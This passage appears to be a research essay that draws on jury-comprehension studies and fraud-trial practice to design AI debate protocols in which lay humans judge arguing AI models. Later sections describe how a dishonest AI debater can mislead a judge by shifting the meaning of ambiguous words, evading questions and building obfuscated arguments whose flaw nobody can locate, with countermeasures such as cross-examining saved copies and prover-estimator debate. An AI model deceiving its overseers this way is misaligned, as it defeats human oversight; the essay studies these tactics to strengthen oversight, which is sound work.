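Rewriting legal instructions in plain language produces the clearest large improvement in understanding. In an experiment described by the Scottish Government, Elwork and colleagues rewrote the instructions for an attempted murder trial in which the defendant pleaded insanity. They used common words and shorter sentences, removed negatives and ordered the ideas more logically. People given the original instructions answered 51% of the questions about the law correctly. A first rewrite raised this to 66% and a second to 80%. Nearly all such research is American, and American instructions tend to be long and complicated, so courts with simpler instructions have less to gain.

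Written instructions also help. In a 2010 study for the Ministry of Justice, Cheryl Thomas showed a trial video to 243 people whom a court in Winchester had summoned for jury service but not selected. Of those who only heard the judge explain self-defence, 31% correctly answered both of two questions about it, compared with 48% of those who also had a written summary. The proportion who got both wrong was 21% without the summary and 16% with it, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Young people the best at understanding judges*. So the summary seems to have helped mainly people who would have understood half the direction without it, and most people who had it still made at least one mistake. The Judicial Communications Office's *Response to jury research* (2010) noted that official guidance already recommended written directions in all but the simplest cases.

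Applying a rule is harder than remembering it, but tying the rule to the evidence can help. In *Directing Jurors in England and Wales* (Nelson, 2013), 102 people watched a film of a simulated rape trial that ended with one of three versions of the judge's speech. The first version used standard legal instructions, the second tied each instruction to the evidence in the case, and the third did the same but was told more like a story. Understanding improved with each step, especially people's ability to apply the law. For the pump debate, this suggests replacing "the seller must be unable to redirect the goods" with "could the company have sent this customer's pumps to somebody else?"

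A route to verdict is a written list of questions that jurors answer in order. Ede and Goodman-Delahunty compared a route with a written summary of the law, using 183 mock jurors in Australia. The Scottish Government reports that the summary helped jurors with simple questions about the law but not with harder ones that required them to apply it, while the route helped with the harder questions but not the simple ones. Each question had only two possible answers, so guessing probably added noise to the results.

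A larger experiment supports the route. In *Asking the right questions*, Spivak (2017) tested four kinds of instruction on 1,007 people called for jury service: standard instructions, plain-language instructions, a checklist, and questions about the facts. People given the questions did better than every other group at deciding whether statements applying the law were true, and they had a large advantage in understanding after discussing the case. Most debate judges decide alone, so they may gain less.

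It is less clear that routes improve real verdicts. Trood, Spivak and Ogloff found that juries given questions about the facts agreed with the trial judge no more often than other juries did. However, jurors' understanding was rated higher when they had the questions, and higher ratings were associated with more agreement. Agreement with the trial judge is an imperfect measure, since the judge may be wrong.

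#### When jurors ignore the route

Some juries hardly use the list of questions they are given. The Scottish Government describes a study of 545 mock jurors in which Ogloff found no benefit from a route, and recordings of the deliberations showed that few juries had used it. In Dann and colleagues' experiment, 20 juries received a series of questions for assessing DNA evidence. Only seven used them at all, and the two that tried to work through the whole list gave up about halfway. In both experiments, the spoken instructions did not explain how to use the list.

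Poor wording can also make a route to verdict less helpful. Wiener and colleagues found that one route improved understanding of death penalty law, but less than plain-language instructions did. The route asked about "mitigating" factors without explaining the term.

New Zealand's courts have nevertheless widely adopted routes. Yvette Tinsley, who worked on the New Zealand juror interviews in the 1990s, says in Victoria University of Wellington's *Verdict on jury reforms* that a district court trial without such guidance would now be rare.

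#### A route for the pump debate

A debate judge could receive a similar list. The accounting standard's conditions for booking a sale of goods that the seller still holds would become four questions:

1. Was there a genuine reason for the company to keep the pumps, such as a request from the customer?
2. Had the company set aside particular pumps for that customer?
3. Were those pumps ready to deliver?
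4. Was the company unable to use those pumps or send them to anyone else?

A single "no" means the company booked the sale too early. The list keeps the judge from awarding the debate to whichever side has more emails, because emails about the first question, however many there are, don't settle the fourth.

The main debate experiments with human judges did not compare judges with and without a list like this. A test could give one group the text of the standard, a second group the list and a third group neither, using both the case where the pumps went to other buyers and the one where they stayed put. Judges given the list would have to answer every question on it before choosing a winner, so they couldn't ignore it as some mock juries did. Their answers would also show where they went wrong. A judge who gets the first three questions right and the fourth wrong needs different help from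 one who answers them all correctly but still picks the wrong debater.

### Questions from the judge

In a survey of 361 jurors in England cited by the Scottish Government, 67% had wanted to ask a question during the trial, but only half of these felt they could. Some thought it wasn't their place, or would have been embarrassed to hear the question read out in court.

When American courts invited questions, most juries asked few. In 130 trials that Mott studied, the median was seven questions, although one jury asked 130. In Heuer and Penrod's first experiment, jurors in 33 trials submitted 88 questions. Lawyers objected to 15, and the judges upheld every objection. Upholding an objection protects the defendant from inadmissible evidence, but the juror may never learn the answer.

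Jurors like being able to ask questions, but there is little sign that it helps them understand the evidence. Dann and colleagues let 20 juries take notes and question two opposing DNA experts, and 14 of them asked at least one question. The 20 juries understood the evidence no better than juries that could do neither. Similarly, Khan and colleagues found that judges who could question AI debaters were no more accurate than judges who couldn't.

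This may be because people ask about what they know they don't understand. A judge who has misunderstood what "control" of the pumps means sees no need to ask about it.

UK AISI lists as an open question whether people can tell right answers from wrong ones more easily if they can query a strong AI model, and which queries work best. One promising variant would ask the judge to state in a sentence what the debaters disagree about, then let each debater correct that statement before the debate continues. This would expose misunderstandings that the judge isn't aware of. An experiment should compare this variant with free questioning and with no questions, and should test whether a dishonest debater could use the corrections to mislead the judge.

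Debaters can question each other too. Barnes and Christiano found in 2020 that a debater could win by using ambiguous words and later changing what they meant. Their remedy was a form of cross-examination in which the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. The copy doesn't know how the argument developed after that point, so it can't adjust its meaning to fit. People can't be copied, so a test with human debaters could only approximate this. UK AISI asks whether experiments can reproduce the benefit, and notes that more recent human debate experiments have not used cross-examination.

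### Glossaries, chronologies and pictures

A glossary defines unfamiliar words, and a chronology puts events in order when the evidence arrives out of sequence. Courts can provide both cheaply, but researchers haven't separated their effects from those of other aids. Dann and colleagues gave some juries a notebook that combined a glossary with a list of witnesses. Kelly tested a package containing a chronology, written directions and a flowchart. The Scottish Government explains that the 92 students in that experiment remembered more facts with the package than with a full transcript, but that nobody can tell which part helped.

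AI debate could allow a cleaner test. Researchers could take a finished debate full of accounting terms and give some judges a neutral glossary, some a dated list of events, some both, and some neither. If the glossary helps judges only when the debater with the right answer uses the jargon, it doesn't protect them from a dishonest debater who uses jargon too.

Pictures have stronger effects, both good and bad. In an experiment by Brewer and colleagues, lay people who heard an explanation of self-defence with animations understood it as well as law students did, while those who heard it without animations understood it less well. In another experiment, Goodman-Delahunty and Hewson gave mock jurors a lesson on DNA evidence. The lesson clearly improved their understanding, and adding images improved it only slightly more.

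Pictures can persuade people even when they teach them little. Park and Feigenson ran three experiments in which 567 students watched lawyers argue a racial discrimination case, with or without PowerPoint slides. The slides helped the students remember the speeches, but also moved their judgements towards the side that used them. Students thought the lawyers with slides were more competent and better prepared. Other mock jurors convicted more often after seeing graphic photographs or a 3D animation of a crime scene. Juries given tablet computers in an early test also convicted more often, and the researchers suspected this was because only the prosecution had supplied pictures.

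Kovera's most effective drawing showed jurors how each flaw in a study undermined its conclusion. A diagram in the pump debate might follow one pump from the December invoice to the lorry that took it to another buyer in January. If one debater may draw such a diagram, the other should be able to mark corrections on it. Researchers could test diagrams by adding them to the correct side's case in half the debates and to the wrong side's case in the other half. If both sides gain equally, the diagrams persuade judges without making them more accurate.

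### Who writes the aid?

In court, the trial judge writes the route to verdict, a list of questions for the jury, and the lawyers can usually comment on a draft before the jury sees it. Under *Singh v R*, a New Zealand case, the list should state the law correctly, remind jurors that the prosecution must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and make clear that they must acquit if they are unsure. The trial judge has the legal training to check all this and no stake in who wins.

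If a question is hard enough, there may be nobody involved in an AI debate who has that combination. The people running the debate can't write the list if they don't know what the answer depends on. The only competent author may be another AI model, which might make the same mistakes as the debaters, especially if it is a copy of them.

The wording of the questions can decide the outcome. Suppose the fourth question in the pump debate asked whether every customer eventually received a pump. The company replaced the pumps it had sent elsewhere, so a lay judge who followed the list perfectly would answer yes and might wrongly conclude that the sales were proper.

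Some aids are much easier for a lay person to check than others:

| Aid | What a lay person or simple software can check | What still requires expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Whether the words appear in the source | Whether a more important passage is missing |
| Chronology | Whether each date matches its document | Whether the list omits an event that matters |
| Glossary | Whether a definition matches a published one | Whether that definition fits this dispute |
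| List of questions | Whether the verdict follows from the answers | Whether these are the right questions |

A protocol could have an AI model draft the aid and let both debaters object before the debate starts. The judge would use the parts both debaters accepted and, for each disputed part, see both versions and the reason for each. The honest debater in the pump case would have a strong reason to object to the altered fourth question. But if the debaters were two copies of one model, they could overlook the same error. A dishonest debater could also overwhelm the judge with objections, so the protocol would need to limit how many objections are allowed.

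UK AISI asks whether people tend to ignore help from AI systems or follow it slavishly. Researchers could test this for these aids by giving some judges a correct list of questions, others a list with one crucial question altered, and others no list. The results would show how often debaters object to the altered question, how often judges notice the error on their own, and how much accuracy falls when nobody catches it. If, for example, a correct list raised accuracy by ten percentage points and one with an undetected error lowered it by thirty, the lists would be worth using only if fewer than one in four contained such an error.

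## Should a lay judge hear the argument or read it?

Most aids that courts give jurors are written versions of things they would otherwise only hear. Jurors need this help partly because of the orality principle, the rule that witnesses give their evidence aloud in court, where the other side can question them. Most AI debates are written, so a debate judge has the whole text but never watches anyone answer a difficult question.

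### What the principle requires

The *Review of the Criminal Courts of England and Wales* (Auld, 2001), which the government commissioned from an appeal judge, found that the orality principle dominated the trial. Under this principle, witnesses normally testify in court about disputed matters from their own direct knowledge. In the pump trial, a warehouse manager would describe how the staff kept the log, and the defence could ask how often they made mistakes.

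Jackson (2023) reviews the many exceptions in *Rethinking the Orality/Confrontation Paradigm in a World of Remote Evidence*. The Criminal Justice Act 2003 made it easier to use the statement of a witness who cannot come to court. It also lets witnesses consult an earlier record if they probably remembered the events much better when they made it. Vulnerable witnesses may testify from behind a screen, by video link or in a recording. Since 2022, judges have been able to order anyone, including the defendant, to take part by video link. The two sides can also agree evidence that neither disputes, and there are some signs that tight legal aid budgets push lawyers to agree more of it.

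Lawyers defend the principle mainly by arguing that questioning a witness in court tests the evidence, that jurors can learn something from the witness's manner, and that a verdict should rest on evidence that the defendant, the jury and the public have all heard.

### Why fraud strains it

Much of the evidence in a fraud case is on paper, and listening to people talk about documents is a slow way to learn their contents. In 1986 Lord Roskill's Fraud Trials Committee wrote that most jurors had "grave difficulties in following the arguments" and remembering the main points of a long, complex case (quoted in Hansard, 1986, the record of Parliament's debates). The committee feared that jurors might acquit because they had not understood the evidence, or convict because they wrongly thought they had. Its summary of recommendations, *The Conduct of the Case in Court*, called for many more written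 summaries, charts and schedules, to avoid "long and tedious oral hearings".

Fifteen years later, Auld found that jurors still learned about a case mainly by listening to the prosecution's opening speech. Judges often told them not to worry about the details because they would hear everything again. While a witness testified, the judge and lawyers followed a copy of the witness's earlier written statement, but the jury had no copy. Juries often asked for one and courts refused, mainly because they feared jurors would give the statement more weight than the testimony.

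A witness's written statement may well be better evidence than their oral testimony, since they usually made it much sooner after the events. Auld quotes the law professor John Spencer, who joked that relying on oral testimony means believing that memory improves with time and that stress helps people remember. Auld proposed letting the written statement serve as the witness's main evidence, as in civil cases, followed by cross-examination.

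Practice has moved some way in this direction. Judges must now make sure that the parties present disputed evidence "in the shortest and clearest way", and jurors may read some statements for themselves. But some barristers still read out long lists of agreed facts, as one did in the Counsel juror's trial. Auld had recommended putting each agreed fact at the right point in a short written account of the case.

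The New Zealand interviews suggest that jurors often struggle to follow and remember spoken evidence. Young and colleagues found that jurors had trouble recalling details of the testimony in 21 of the 48 trials, and 16 juries asked the court to read evidence back to them. In 11 trials, jurors mentioned without prompting that they or others had found it hard to concentrate. In fraud trials, jurors found their copies of the financial documents almost indispensable. But some files were arranged by document type instead of by charge, so jurors had to work out which papers belonged to which charge.

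These jurors' complaints don't prove that they would have understood the evidence better by reading it. To find out, researchers could present the same accounting dispute to some people aloud and to others on paper, give both groups the same amount of time, and test both what they remember and whether they can apply the accounting rule.

### Watching the witness

The value of seeing a witness's manner is the least supported of the three justifications. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 206 documents in which a total of 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They recognised 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies.

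Seeing the speaker did not help. In experiments that compared formats directly, people did about equally well with a transcript, a sound recording or a video with sound. They did worse with silent video, where they could judge only by the speaker's manner. Across all the studies, people who watched silent video were right 50.5% of the time.

Later experiments have produced conflicting results on whether seeing the speaker makes people worse at detecting lies. Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026), in *I Told You So!*, expected it would. They asked 246 people to judge short accounts of bad experiences, such as accidents or crimes. Each person received four true accounts and four invented ones, all in the same format.

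| Format | True accounts judged correctly | False accounts judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 61% | 39% |
| Transcript | 59% | 39% |
| Video with sound | 58% | 37% |

The small differences between formats were not statistically significant. People tended to believe what they heard or read, so they judged true accounts more accurately than false ones.

These accounts lasted about a minute and a half, and the interviewer asked a few open questions without challenging the answers. Jurors may watch a witness for days and can compare the testimony with documents. But if they do better, it is probably because they have more to check, not because they can read faces.

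A witness's manner can also mislead jurors. Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they have a strong motive to be believed. They suggest that a truthful person who is afraid of being disbelieved may resemble the popular image of a liar. An innocent finance director facing prison has good reason to fear this. Yet judges in the New Zealand trials routinely told jurors to pay attention to witnesses' demeanour, and 14 of the verdicts depended essentially on whom the jury believed.

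There is even less reason to give AI debaters faces or voices. A synthetic voice can sound calm whatever it is saying, and if a certain tone won debates, training would teach both debaters to use it.

### Questioning the witness

Auld doubted that a witness's manner was a reliable guide to honesty, but still wanted witnesses to testify aloud when their reliability was in dispute. Questioning can reveal whether an account is consistent with itself, with what the witness said before and with the other evidence. In the Jubilee Line trial, questioning exposed what Mr Ibson's analogy of the builder and the householder had left out.

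Live questioning also makes evasion easier to notice. If a written statement avoids an awkward point, the reader may never realise it exists. A barrister can ask a witness about the point, and ask again if the witness answers a different question. Jurors in New Zealand were suspicious of witnesses who were evasive or contradicted themselves, though many accepted other parts of the testimony if the witness had an understandable reason for the lie or contradiction.

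Jackson points out growing doubts about how well cross-examination uncovers the truth, and its record with expert witnesses is mixed. But the checks Auld describes depend on what the witness says, so they would also work in writing if the witness had to answer.

### Giving everyone the same evidence

The remaining justification for oral hearings concerns fairness as well as accuracy. Jackson argues that defendants should be able to take part in their own trials by challenging the evidence against them and, if they wish, testifying in front of the jury. This would be a reason to hold oral hearings even if juries that read the evidence made fewer mistakes.

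Jurors who hear the same evidence may still remember it differently, though, and giving them only some of it in writing can lead them to examine that part more closely. In two of the New Zealand trials, jurors had the defendant's statement to the police in writing but not the complainant's. They felt that they had examined his story in much more detail than hers.

A full transcript would put both sides' evidence in writing. Thirty of the jurors Young and colleagues interviewed volunteered that they should have received the judge's complete notes of the evidence. According to the Scottish Government, judges in the Australian state of Victoria may give the jury a transcript of some or all of the evidence, while courts in Queensland usually read passages back on request.

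The Scottish Government found only two experiments on giving jurors a full transcript. In one, by Horowitz and Forsterlee, a transcript helped jurors remember the evidence about as much as taking notes did, but unlike taking notes, it did not help juries reach the legally correct awards. Searching a transcript would be much harder after a three-month fraud trial.

The transcript of an AI debate is usually short. In Khan and colleagues' experiment it was no more than 900 words, which a judge can reread in a few minutes. The debate judge therefore gets the main benefit of a transcript without searching through months of testimony.

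### What a debate judge gains and loses by reading

Reading lets debate judges go at their own pace, return to an earlier claim and compare a quotation with its source. It also lets them skim, as some participants in the Brown experiment seem to have done.

But judges may still miss evasion when they have the text in front of them. Barnes and colleagues began with written debates in which the two sides took turns making statements of up to 350 characters. Dishonest debaters ignored questions, pretended not to understand them or replied with questions of their own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered. The debates remained unreliable even with very capable judges who spent about an hour on them and could interact with the debaters.

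The researchers then required each round to focus on one disputed claim from the previous round, so that a debater could not keep changing the subject. This revealed a problem with ambiguous language. In a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside, one debater sometimes used "the iceberg" to mean the ice and the air together, and sometimes to mean only the ice. Each statement was true under one of these meanings, but the whole argument did not hold under either.

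The same thing could happen in the pump debate. Suppose a debater writes that the company had "set aside" the pumps for its customers and so could book the sales. This might mean the order book reserved a number of pumps for each customer, which is true but does not meet the accounting standard's condition. Or it might mean the warehouse had labelled particular pumps with customers' names, which would meet the condition but is false. If the opponent disputes the fact, the debater can point to the order book. If the opponent says an order book isn't enough, the debater can argue as if the pumps had been labelled.

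### Questioning an earlier copy of the debater

In court, a barrister might ask the witness what "set aside" means. An AI debater that has followed the whole argument could choose whichever meaning is now more useful. Barnes and colleagues proposed their saved copies to prevent this. In the pump case, questioning one would work as follows:

1. The system saves a copy of the debater immediately after it writes that the company had set aside the pumps.
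2. The opponent asks the copy whether this means labels on particular pumps or numbers in the order book. The question and the answer may each have up to 200 characters, and the judge does not see them yet.
3. The copy answers without knowing which part of the argument the opponent will attack.
4. If the copy says "numbers in the order book", the opponent argues that the accounting standard requires more. If it says "labels", the opponent argues that the pumps had none.
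5. If the debater later gives the other meaning, the opponent shows the judge the copy's answer. If the copy avoids the question, the opponent can show the judge that instead.

The opponent can put the same question to several fresh copies of the debater, perhaps ten, which cannot communicate with one another. If the debater has not settled on a meaning, the copies will probably give conflicting answers. The judge reads only the answers the opponent quotes, so the questioning takes little of the judge's time.

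This resembles confronting a witness with an earlier statement, except that a saved copy can also answer questions nobody thought to ask at the time, and its memory hasn't faded.

#### Why copies help in theory

Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with 2ⁿ steps. One debater describes the computer's state at the start, halfway through and at the end. If the final state is wrong, at least one half must contain a mistake. The opponent challenges a half with a mistake, the first debater describes the state at its midpoint, and they repeat the process. After *n* challenges, only one step is left for the judge to check. For a computation of about a million steps, this takes 20 challenges.

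This method fails if each state is too long to write out. The debater can describe a midpoint vaguely and fill in the details later to suit whichever half the opponent attacks. With cross-examination, the opponent can ask earlier copies of the debater for individual digits of the midpoint. Those copies don't know which half the opponent will attack, so they can't adjust their answers to suit.

In complexity theory terms, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from the class PSPACE to the class NEXP, which most researchers believe is larger. NEXP includes problems whose solutions may be far too long for the judge to read. The proof assumes ideal debaters, each of which knows how the other would answer any question.

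#### What could go wrong

Cross-examination establishes what a debater means, but the debater can still lie. If the copy and the debater both say that the pumps had labels, the opponent still needs evidence that the pumps had none. Cross-examination also doesn't help when an argument is so large that neither debater can find the flaw.

Barnes and colleagues thought cross-examination helped in practice, but they gave no success rates. They worried that training might be unstable, because each debater would have a reason to be unpredictable to its opponent but consistent with its own copies. Letting the opponent choose among ten answers is also risky, because the judge might see an honest debater's one clumsy answer and none of its nine clear ones.

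They also designed a version for people, but had not tested it. Each debater has a partner who waits outside. If a debater seems to have changed the meaning of a claim, that debater's partner reads the debate only up to the claim and answers the same question as the debater. The opponent's partner then compares the two answers. The opponent wins if their partner can tell which answer came from the debater's partner.

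### Who should speak first?

In an English criminal trial, the prosecution presents its evidence first, so jurors may have built a story around it before they hear the defence. In three of the New Zealand trials, the defence gave its opening speech early, and Young and colleagues report that jurors greatly appreciated this.

Barnes and colleagues had both debaters write their opening arguments at the same time, without seeing each other's, and then write their objections at the same time. They were concerned that going first or last might give one side an advantage. They had also noticed that dishonest debaters often broke the question down misleadingly and then made claims that were individually true. An honest debater who could only attack this argument seemed to do worse than one who also presented a positive case.

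Taking turns has an advantage too, because each debater can respond to what the other has just written. If both write at once, one may defend the replacement of the missing pumps while the other discusses the customers' emails, and neither point gets an answer until the next round. In the final round, each can introduce claims that the other has no chance to rebut, whereas with alternating turns only the last speaker can.

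Barnes and colleagues gave reasons for simultaneous turns but did not measure their effect, and the Brown experiment could not isolate the effect of speaking order. A reasonable format to test would have simultaneous opening arguments, alternating replies in a random order, and no new evidence in the final turn. Researchers should run each question twice, once with each side replying first, and compare the results with debates in which every turn is simultaneous.

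### Which parts of orality are worth copying?

The feature of oral trials most worth copying in AI debate is the duty to answer an opponent's questions. The protocol can require this in writing, so the judge doesn't hear a voice or see a face that might sway them. Letting debaters question earlier copies of their opponent could make questioning more effective than it is in court, but researchers still need to measure how much it improves human judges' accuracy.

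The rule that everyone should have the same evidence is also worth keeping. Cross-examination as Barnes and colleagues designed it partly breaks this rule, because the questioning takes place out of the judge's sight and one side chooses what to quote. The protocol should save every question and answer and let the other debater quote from them too. If the opponent in the pump debate shows the judge one clumsy answer about what "set aside" meant, the debater could then reply with the nine clear ones.

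## Can a case too large for a lay judge be divided?

Questioning can settle what a single claim means, but it doesn't make a long case shorter. Courts shorten fraud trials by dropping charges, agreeing facts or holding separate trials. One form of AI debate narrows the case much further, so the judge rules on a single small part of the argument.

### How courts cut a fraud case down

The Blue Arrow appeal, which Tan (1992) summarises in *Law Report*, shows the harm of narrowing a case too late. Prosecutors alleged that bankers and advisers had rigged the market so that the company Blue Arrow could complete a share issue. The charge had 19 parts and covered three months. The trial judge refused a proposal from defence lawyers to limit it to two days in September 1987, when the defendants had allegedly agreed that some shares would be taken up late.

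The jury retired a year to the day after the trial began. By then the judge had changed his approach and summed up only on the late take-up of shares. He referred to 23 of the 94 prosecution witnesses and to 68 of the 956 pages of exhibits. The Court of Appeal quashed all four convictions. The lawyers had addressed the jury on a different and much larger case, and nobody had settled how most of the evidence related to the remaining issue. The appeal judges thought the trial could have been fair and manageable, but only if someone had cut the case down at the start.

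Many prosecutors include everything for fear of omitting the item that would have secured a conviction, according to Michael O'Kane, a defence solicitor and former prosecutor. He was speaking to Robins, who covered the Jubilee Line collapse for The Lawyer. According to a law report in The Independent, another court held that prosecutors in a long case must decide how much relevant evidence to leave out for the sake of time and clarity.

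The main guidance is now the Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales' *Control and Management of Heavy Fraud and Other Complex Criminal Cases* (2005), a protocol issued on the day the Jubilee Line trial collapsed. It sets a target of three months for most trials. One judge manages the case from beginning to end. The prosecution writes a short outline of its main facts and evidence, the defence says what it disputes, and the judge and advocates work out which facts can be agreed. Opposing experts meet and write a joint statement of where they differ. If the trial would still be too long, the judge can press the prosecution to drop charges or defendants, or order separate trials (severance).

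This can remove much of the case, because in many fraud trials the two sides don't seriously dispute what happened, but do dispute what each defendant knew and whether he or she was honest. In the pump trial, a one-page schedule could record which pumps left the warehouse and when, so the jury could spend its time on the accounting rule and the two directors.

HMCPSI thought that the Jubilee Line trial would probably have ended differently if the lawyers and the court had followed such practice more closely. Dropping count 2 would have done little harm to the prosecution's case, since that count added nothing material to the overall wrongdoing alleged.

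### What a smaller case leaves out

Separate trials can be unfair to the prosecution. The Lord Chief Justice of England and Wales gives the example of a businessman who says his accountant approved a transaction, and an accountant who denies it. A jury that tries them together can compare their stories. If two juries try them separately, each defendant can blame someone who isn't in the dock, and both may be acquitted.

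English criminal courts can divide a case by separating charges or defendants. Civil courts in the United States sometimes divide a case by issue instead, so that jurors decide whether a chemical can cause a disease before they hear how ill the people suing are. Horowitz and Bordens tested this in 1990 with mock juries in a toxic chemical case. Juries that took the issues separately found for the people suing less often than juries that heard everything together, but awarded more when they did. Dividing a case can therefore change who wins, but because this case had no known right answer, the experiment can't show whether separation made the juries more rigorous or merely kept them from hearing about the harm.

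A fraud may also be visible only in the whole pattern. Suppose the pump company recorded 12 sales in the wrong year. An honest slip would be about as likely to reduce the year's profit as to inflate it, so a jury that heard about one inflated figure would learn very little. But if all 12 inflated profit, the jury would have strong evidence of dishonesty, because the chance of 12 honest, independent slips all doing so is about 1 in 4,096. A prosecutor who dropped 11 of them to save time would lose that evidence. Listing all 12 in a schedule agreed with the defence, and calling witnesses about only two or three, would preserve the pattern without lengthening the trial much.

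### Debates that narrow to one point

In recursive debate, the debaters break a claim into parts, pick a part they disagree about, break that into parts, and so on until the dispute is small enough for a lay judge. The rules that Barnes and colleagues used in 2019 work roughly as follows:

1. Each debater supports an answer with two to four short claims.
2. Each may object to the other's claims or to the way they fit together.
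3. A debater who receives an objection either concedes it or challenges it.
4. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round.
5. When no challenges remain, or after a fixed number of rounds, the debate judge rules on the last dispute. Whoever wins it wins the whole debate.

The pump debate might begin with whether the company could book the £40 million, move to whether it could have sent the pumps to other buyers, and end with whether the log entry for 8 January shows a particular pump leaving. The judge rules only on that last question, whereas a jury in a shortened trial still has to hear all that remains of the case and put it together.

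The problem of patterns arises here too, since a set of true but misleading claims gives the opponent nothing false to attack. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano therefore added a question to every round: given these claims, which answer is better? With the 12 slips, the honest debater could concede that any one of them might be innocent and then debate whether all 12 could be.

### How little the judge has to decide

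If a judge had to rule on every step of a long argument, small error rates would add up. Suppose there are 40 steps and the judge gets each right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting all 40 right is

0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.67

or about 67%. To have a 99% chance of getting them all right, the judge could make only about one mistake in every 4,000 steps.

Recursive debate seems to avoid this, because the judge rules on one step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little an ideal judge would need to read. One debater writes out every step of a computation, and the other either accepts it or names a step that doesn't follow from the steps before it. The judge reads the number of that step, its result and the two inputs it depends on. For a computation with *s* steps, this comes to at most

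log₂(*s*) + 3

bits, where a bit is a single yes or no. A computation of a million steps needs about 23. More generally, the judge never needs more than a logarithmic number of bits for any problem that this kind of debate can settle efficiently.

These are steps of pure logic, such as "both inputs are yes, so the output is yes", but deciding whether a customer's email gave a genuine reason to store pumps requires reading more than one bit. The debaters also choose which step the judge sees. If a judge is right about 99 kinds of question in 100 but wrong every time about the other kind, a dishonest debater has an incentive to steer the debate to that kind.

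The proof also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so the second debater can always find the faulty step. Real debaters often can't.

### Arguments too large to check

In experiments with human debaters, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build an "obfuscated argument", which contains a fatal error that neither side can locate. The honest debater knows the conclusion is wrong, but can say only that each step has a small chance of being the faulty one.

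Their simplest illustration is a 617-digit number called RSA-2048. A quick test proves that it has smaller factors, without revealing what they are. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, and supports this by claiming that it has no prime factor below some number *X* and none above *X*. At least one of those two supporting claims must be false. But an honest debater who could reliably tell which one, round after round, would eventually find the factors, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time.

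Barnes and Christiano thought a judge could probably learn to distrust this argument, since testing a number is plainly easier than searching for its factors. They worried more about a general recipe for such arguments. The dishonest debater makes a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about a 50% chance of being true if it is wrong, then supports that claim with another chosen the same way. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about 1 in 1,000. But the debater doesn't know which are false, so questioning can't reveal the flaw. As far as the researchers could tell, they could build such an argument for every physics question they had been studying.

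Honest arguments can look much the same. One that was only partly written out already had about 30 claims, and the largest disagreement over any final claim was between probabilities of about 100% and 96%. A lay judge can hardly be expected to tell those two probabilities apart. Part of the difficulty is that experts often rely on experience and concepts that a layperson lacks. The explanation they write for a layperson may differ so much from their own reasoning that they can't easily spot a mistake in it.

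A protocol therefore needs a rule for arguments in which nobody has found a flaw. Accepting them lets a dishonest debater win by obfuscation, but rejecting them also rejects many long, honest arguments. A criminal court resolves this kind of doubt in favour of the defendant because it regards a wrongful conviction as worse than a wrongful acquittal. AI debate has no agreed view on which mistake is worse.

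Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a debater to find a single flaw, or robust enough to be wrong only if it contains many flaws. Buhl and colleagues write that debate still needs, among other things, a solution to obfuscated arguments if it is to help show that an AI system is safe.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a way to defeat an obfuscated argument without locating its flaw. One AI, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only says how likely each part is to be true. Slightly simplified, the debate runs like this:

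1. The prover says whether a claim is true. The estimator gives a probability that it is, and the prover earns a small reward that is larger the more the estimator agrees.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and divides the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims. Together these imply a new probability for the larger claim.
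4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference and the estimator loses them. If it differs in the other direction, the estimator gains.
5. The prover picks the smaller claim whose probability seems most wrong, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 for that claim.
6. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim, and the prover's score depends on how far the estimator's probability was from the person's answer.

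Suppose a dishonest prover divides a false claim into ten parts, one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator gives each part a 90% chance of being true. It can still reject the whole claim, because one false part makes the whole claim false. Whichever part the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way again, the error shrinks to about one point. The estimator can therefore keep the prover's reward close to zero without finding the flaw.

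An estimator can't win by doubting everything, either. If it gives a true claim a low probability, it must also give low probabilities to some of the claim's parts or contradict itself. An honest prover can trace the error through those parts until it reaches one that a person can check. The available points grow with each round, so the prover gains more when the error is exposed than it lost in earlier rounds.

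The mathematical guarantee requires an honest prover who knows the answer to every smaller claim. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, and the amount it needs grows very fast with the number of parts. Going from three parts to ten raises the paper's bound about seven-million-fold. Training must also let the estimator adapt to the prover's strategy. Even then, the guarantee applies to the average over many questions, so the debaters could still get a particular one wrong.

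#### Why the argument must be stable

The most restrictive assumption is stability, which limits how much a conclusion may depend on small errors in its parts. An argument is *ρ*-stable if, whenever each part has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability *ρ* × *ε* of changing. (An error in the original definition undermined the main theorem. Three researchers who then joined the project found and fixed it.)

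A low *ρ* also makes it easier to catch a false argument by checking one part at random, since the chance of finding a false part is at least 1 in *ρ*:

| Claim | What would overturn it | *ρ* | Chance that one check exposes a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of studies show that a drug works, so most do | A quarter of the favourable studies being wrong | about 4 | at least 1 in 4 |
| 50 of 99 studies show that it works, so most do | Any one of the 50 being wrong | 50 | at least 1 in 50 |
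| All 40 steps of an argument are right | Any one of the 40 being wrong | 40 | at least 1 in 40 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect legal arguments to be fairly stable, because they combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. That seems right for the question of what a finance director knew, if dozens of emails all support the same answer. It is less true of the whole offence, because the prosecution has to prove every element. The four conditions in the accounting standard are also all necessary, but with only four of them *ρ* is no higher than in the first row of the table. Tracing money through 40 transfers between bank accounts would be much more fragile, because every transfer has to be right.

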